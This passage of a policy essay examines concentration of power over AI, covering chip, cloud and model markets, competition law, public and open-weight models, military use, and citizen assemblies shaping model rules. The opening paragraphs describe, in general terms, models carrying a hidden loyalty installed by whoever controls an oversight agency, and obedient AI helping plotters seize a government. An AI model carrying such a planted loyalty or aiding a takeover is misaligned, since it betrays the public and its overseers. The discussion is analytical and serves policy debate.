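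The record of past coups is somewhat reassuring. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. Very few took place in rich, long-established democracies. Automation will also be uneven, so a plotter would probably have obedient AI in some offices and suspicious people in others. But the plotters in all of those attempts needed other people's cooperation. South Korea's institutions held partly because soldiers were slow to carry out orders, and that protection would be missing in an army whose machines carried them out without delay.

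Tight oversight could itself give the state too much power. Suppose a national agency could inspect every powerful model, approve its rules and decide which orders it must treat as lawful. The agency might prevent a coup by a company if it were honest, but a president who took control of it could have a hidden loyalty installed in all of those models at once, with official approval. Hindustan Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If he chose its members and could dismiss them, the committee would do little to restrain him.

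Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for spreading power broadly instead, according to the Los Angeles Times. They compare AI to the car, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. OpenAI benefits from wide use of its products, and the comparison leaves out the risk that AI could help someone take over a government, but their concern about relying on one protector is reasonable.

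Oversight can be divided too. Voters in California and Delaware elect attorneys general whom no president can dismiss, and both have acted against OpenAI. The federal government may limit their freedom to do so, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At least two teams of auditors that answer to different institutions should also examine the same model, because anyone skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty has also learned a good deal about how to plant one.

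## Spreading control through competition, public ownership and participation

Auditors and attorneys general try to restrain companies that already have great power over a state. Governments can also try to keep any company from gaining that much power, by spreading control over the chips, cloud computing, data and leading models that AI depends on. This is what Leo means when he writes of freeing technology from monopoly. But spreading control makes it harder to meet his other demand, that AI be separated from military logic, because armies can also use technology that is open to everyone.

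### Who controls AI in 2026

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and all four rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and cars, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher.

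Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Contract chipmaking scores about 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC's share.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, look less dominant. Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, and SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% or 3%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The concentration score for the world market is only about 1,400. But in Britain, Amazon and Microsoft have about 40%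 each and Google 10%, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). Those shares give a score of at least 3,300. The British score is a better guide to the choices open to a hospital in Leeds, which gains nothing from Alibaba's sales in China.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than the cloud market. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google owning about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

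The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

| Developer | Computing power in use | Likely range | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
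| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent company |

These five developers together use the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, less than a third of the world's total. Google has a quarter of the world's computing power, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, which puts the total at about 20 million. The developers' share may grow much larger within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For now, the cloud companies have a lot of power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power, have invested in it, and sell models that compete with Claude.

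Control over models is better measured by what customers would lose by leaving a supplier than by market share, because customers of a large supplier may still find it easy to leave. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A tax office could probably accept that gap if its staff could move their work to an open-weight model.

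Data is a barrier to competition when competitors can't get something equivalent. Wikipedia isn't a barrier because anyone can copy it, but only Google has decades of records of what billions of people searched for and clicked on.

### Subsidiarity and shared data

Catholic teaching has mostly used subsidiarity to argue that the state should not take over what families, towns and associations can do themselves. In paragraph 71 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo applies it to technology companies as well. He argues that companies, rather than the state, hold the highest level of power in digital life and decide who gets access, what people see and even what economic opportunities they have. He wants independent checks on these companies, transparency about their algorithms, fair access to data, and ways for people to appeal. In paragraph 72 he asks states and international institutions to make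 rules that give schools, universities, religious bodies and local communities a voice.

Suppose a school uses an AI tutor. Subsidiarity suggests that teachers should decide when pupils use it, the school should decide whether to buy it, and parliament should decide what the company may do with pupils' records. The company would still fix security flaws, since nobody else can. In practice, the company can change overnight how the tutor teaches, and teachers may learn of the change only from their pupils. More competition might not help, because suppliers could all offer the same terms. Leo writes in paragraph 109 that communities need to make "choices and corrections" themselves, not just oversee standards set by others.

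Subsidiarity also limits how widely control should spread. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, no single school or company should decide to release it, because an outbreak would reach people who had no part in the decision. The lowest level able to make that decision may be a national government or even an international body.

In paragraph 108, Leo argues that because many people contribute to data, its ownership cannot be left solely in private hands. He wants societies to "think creatively" about managing data as a shared good, but he doesn't say who should manage it.

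In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It holds them as a guardian for the community, and its licence allows others to use them only for the benefit of Māori people. But OpenAI later trained its Whisper speech model partly on some 1,400 hours of Māori audio from the internet. A community that governs the data it collects still needs a law to govern copies that are already public.

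A national government could pool far more data than a broadcaster, and would then know more about its citizens than most companies do. The police or the army might want to use the data too. Sharing data widely therefore requires limits on what the state may do with it.

### Competition law and separating clouds from models

Competition law can limit a company's power without proof that its AI is dangerous. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers, although they don't meet the law's size thresholds. It pointed to the high cost of switching, and found that a cloud company's AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" for customers, according to The Brussels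 Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

Gatekeepers have to let customers take their data elsewhere and make their services work with those of competitors. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Microsoft objects that the Commission has overlooked Google. It has a point, because Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to September while Microsoft's grew by 48%. But Google's growth doesn't make it cheaper for Microsoft's existing customers to leave. The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December, although TechRadar expects one within weeks (*Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, 2026).

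Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the same two companies and chose a gentler remedy. In July 2025 it found that customers very rarely switch clouds, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). This is partly because they must pay a fee to move their data out. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, a customer with a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pay $50,000. Engineers also have to rewrite software they built for one company's systems, which can cost much more.

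The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider designating both companies, which would let it impose binding rules. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted their voluntary promises to reduce fees and make their services work together better, according to Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026). It also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, for which Microsoft charges more when customers run it on a competitor's cloud. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would designate Microsoft for that software.

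None of these measures would separate cloud companies from their AI models. A stricter law could let a company rent out computers or sell frontier models, but not both. Anthropic would then no longer depend on cloud companies whose own models compete with Claude.

The United States tried something similar with railways that owned coal mines, since a railway could favour its own coal by giving other mines worse rates or fewer wagons. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. But in 1909 the Supreme Court interpreted the law so narrowly that a railway could still carry coal for a company whose shares it owned. It took years of further lawsuits to make some of the biggest coal railways give up their mines. A law on AI would need to cover investments from the start, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Google owns part of Anthropic.

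In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the demand in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended consequences. That September, the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant, but let it keep Chrome.

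Separation has drawbacks too. Google designs its own AI chips partly for its own models, and this has given Nvidia a serious competitor. More developers could also make the race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Competition law is safer where companies compete on price and reliability than where they compete to build the most powerful model. Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers help customers without paying anyone to join that race.

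### Public computers and public models

A government can also build its own AI. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of models they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published the parameters, the training method and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check the models much more thoroughly than they can check Claude or GPT.

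The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly a third of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Apertus is a real public alternative for translating or summarising documents, especially in languages that companies neglect, but it was far behind the most capable models when it was released.

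Europe's largest public AI computer, JUPITER in Germany, opened that same month with about 24,000 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Scientists in many fields have to share it, and by the end of the year OpenAI was using about 70 times as much computing power. A government that wanted a public developer at the frontier would have to spend many billions of euros, and would buy its chips from Nvidia and indirectly from TSMC.

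A public model can be useful without being the best in the world. If a benefits office could move its work to a public model within a month, its commercial supplier would find it harder to dictate terms. The public model would have to be good enough for the job, and officials would need to practise switching to it, much as a hospital tests its backup generator.

Public ownership does not by itself keep AI away from military work. The American government owns El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, and uses it mainly to maintain nuclear weapons.

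### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have weakened the leading developers faster than any competition authority has. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests of mathematics and programming, under a licence that let anyone use, change or sell it. Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their cloud customers within two weeks. Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

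A downloaded model makes its user independent of the developer, who can't withdraw it or secretly change it, but she still needs hardware to run it. Even loading a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small town would probably rent them from Amazon or Microsoft, and would then depend on a cloud company instead of an AI developer, though it could take the same model to another cloud.

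Armies can also adapt openly released models. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military questions and named it ChatBIT. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to stop them.

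It isn't clear how much this helped China's army. The researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for training a language model, and no outsider has confirmed that soldiers used ChatBIT. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on its own AI. That reply has become more convincing since Chinese companies began releasing strong models. But those releases also mean that any army, however poor, can start from a model only a few months behind the frontier.

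### Letting the public set a model's rules

Competition and open release give people more models to choose from. Most users will never train a model, but they could still have a say in the rules it follows. The best-known experiment with this is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly reflected the adult population in age, sex, income and region, but excluded people who knew too little about AI.

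The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the organisers kept statements that had support across the groups. For example, they left out a proposal to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities because the groups disagreed about it. The organisers edited the statements they kept into a constitution of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

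Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and a comparable one on the company's own. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability. This is good evidence that a developer can use public rules without making its model worse, though it comes from only two small models and one set of tests.

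The experiment gave the public much less power than the word "constitution" suggests. Anthropic and its partner chose the question, wrote the statements that started the discussion, removed statements they considered irrelevant or duplicate, and decided how much agreement was enough. Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

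In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts and give their reasons. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. The participants influenced rules for products that hundreds of millions of people use, but OpenAI wrote the prompts and decided which criticisms to accept.

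Taiwan held the exercise with the clearest connection to binding rules. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, from those who replied, chose a group of about 450 that resembled the population. They spent a day in small online groups discussing how large platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry and its advisers chose the subject. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, partly to stop scams that use AI to imitate celebrities.

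A random sample of 450 people will usually come within about five percentage points of the whole population's view, although people who answer a ministry's text message may not be typical. Only Parliament's law was binding, and Parliament might have passed it without the assembly, since voters were already angry about the scams. The law governs advertisements, not how companies train their models.

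A legislature could give an assembly more power over models without letting 450 people rule everyone else. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters approved a change in a national referendum the next year. For AI, a law could let an assembly choose its own questions and require a developer to either adopt the assembly's rules or defend its refusal before a regulator. The assembly would also need independent experts, because participants who learn about a model only from the company that made it are likely to overlook the same problems the company does.

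### Spreading control without arming everyone

Leo's two demands conflict most directly over open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's monopoly on it but also lets any army use it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse military users, but everyone else then has to accept its terms.

Close control doesn't reliably keep AI away from armies either. Claude has never been an open-weight model, yet American forces used it in operations against Iran. Keeping models closed mostly determines which army gets the best ones. A government that restricts them to its own forces may weaken its enemies, but it still treats AI as a means of defeating rivals.

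One compromise is to release a model in stages. OpenAI tried a form of this in 2019 because it thought GPT-2 might help people spread disinformation. It released a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, watched for misuse, and published the full model in November. A developer could offer a model to vetted users first, then to the public through its own servers, and publish the weights only after outside tests. It can enforce the early stages by checking customers' identities, monitoring their use and closing accounts. A regulator could require evidence of safety before each new stage.

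The developer loses this control for good once it publishes the weights, so the effect of staged access depends on the length of the delay. Suppose it holds back a frontier model for a year, while its competitors' open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier. By the time it publishes, its model will be about eight months behind theirs. Armies will gain little from the release, and so will schools and small companies. A shorter delay would make the model more useful to all of them. Staged access can let the developer find dangerous abilities before a model spreads, but it can't give civilians a strong model while withholding it from soldiers. It also works only if competitors wait too.

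A licence that bars military use tries to limit an AI model to civilian users. The developer can sue a user who breaks it, which will probably deter a defence contractor with lawyers and auditors in the same country. It will hardly deter a foreign army, which works in secret and may be outside the court's jurisdiction, so the licence mainly restrains armies that respect the law. The developer can also weaken the ban by making exceptions, as Meta did for American defence agencies.

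A ban on military use would also be hard to word. It is unclear whether it should cover an army hospital that uses the model to plan surgery, or a civilian mapping company that sells its results to an air force. A licence that banned only selecting targets and controlling weapons would be clearer, but it would still allow most military uses. Many programmers also object to such terms on principle, since the standard definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to exclude any field of work.

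Public ownership offers a better chance of meeting both demands, as long as the public body keeps the model's weights private. It could let schools, hospitals and small companies use the model on public servers, and open its records to auditors and the courts. The law could require it to refuse military customers. If it published the weights, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus, armies could download them too. Keeping them private gives the public body a monopoly over its own model, so users would still need other suppliers and a right of appeal. The public body would also need many more chips than European governments now own.

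The legal ban would last only as long as politicians supported it. Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. In 2024, as Germany rearmed in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Bavaria's parliament prohibited its universities from having them.
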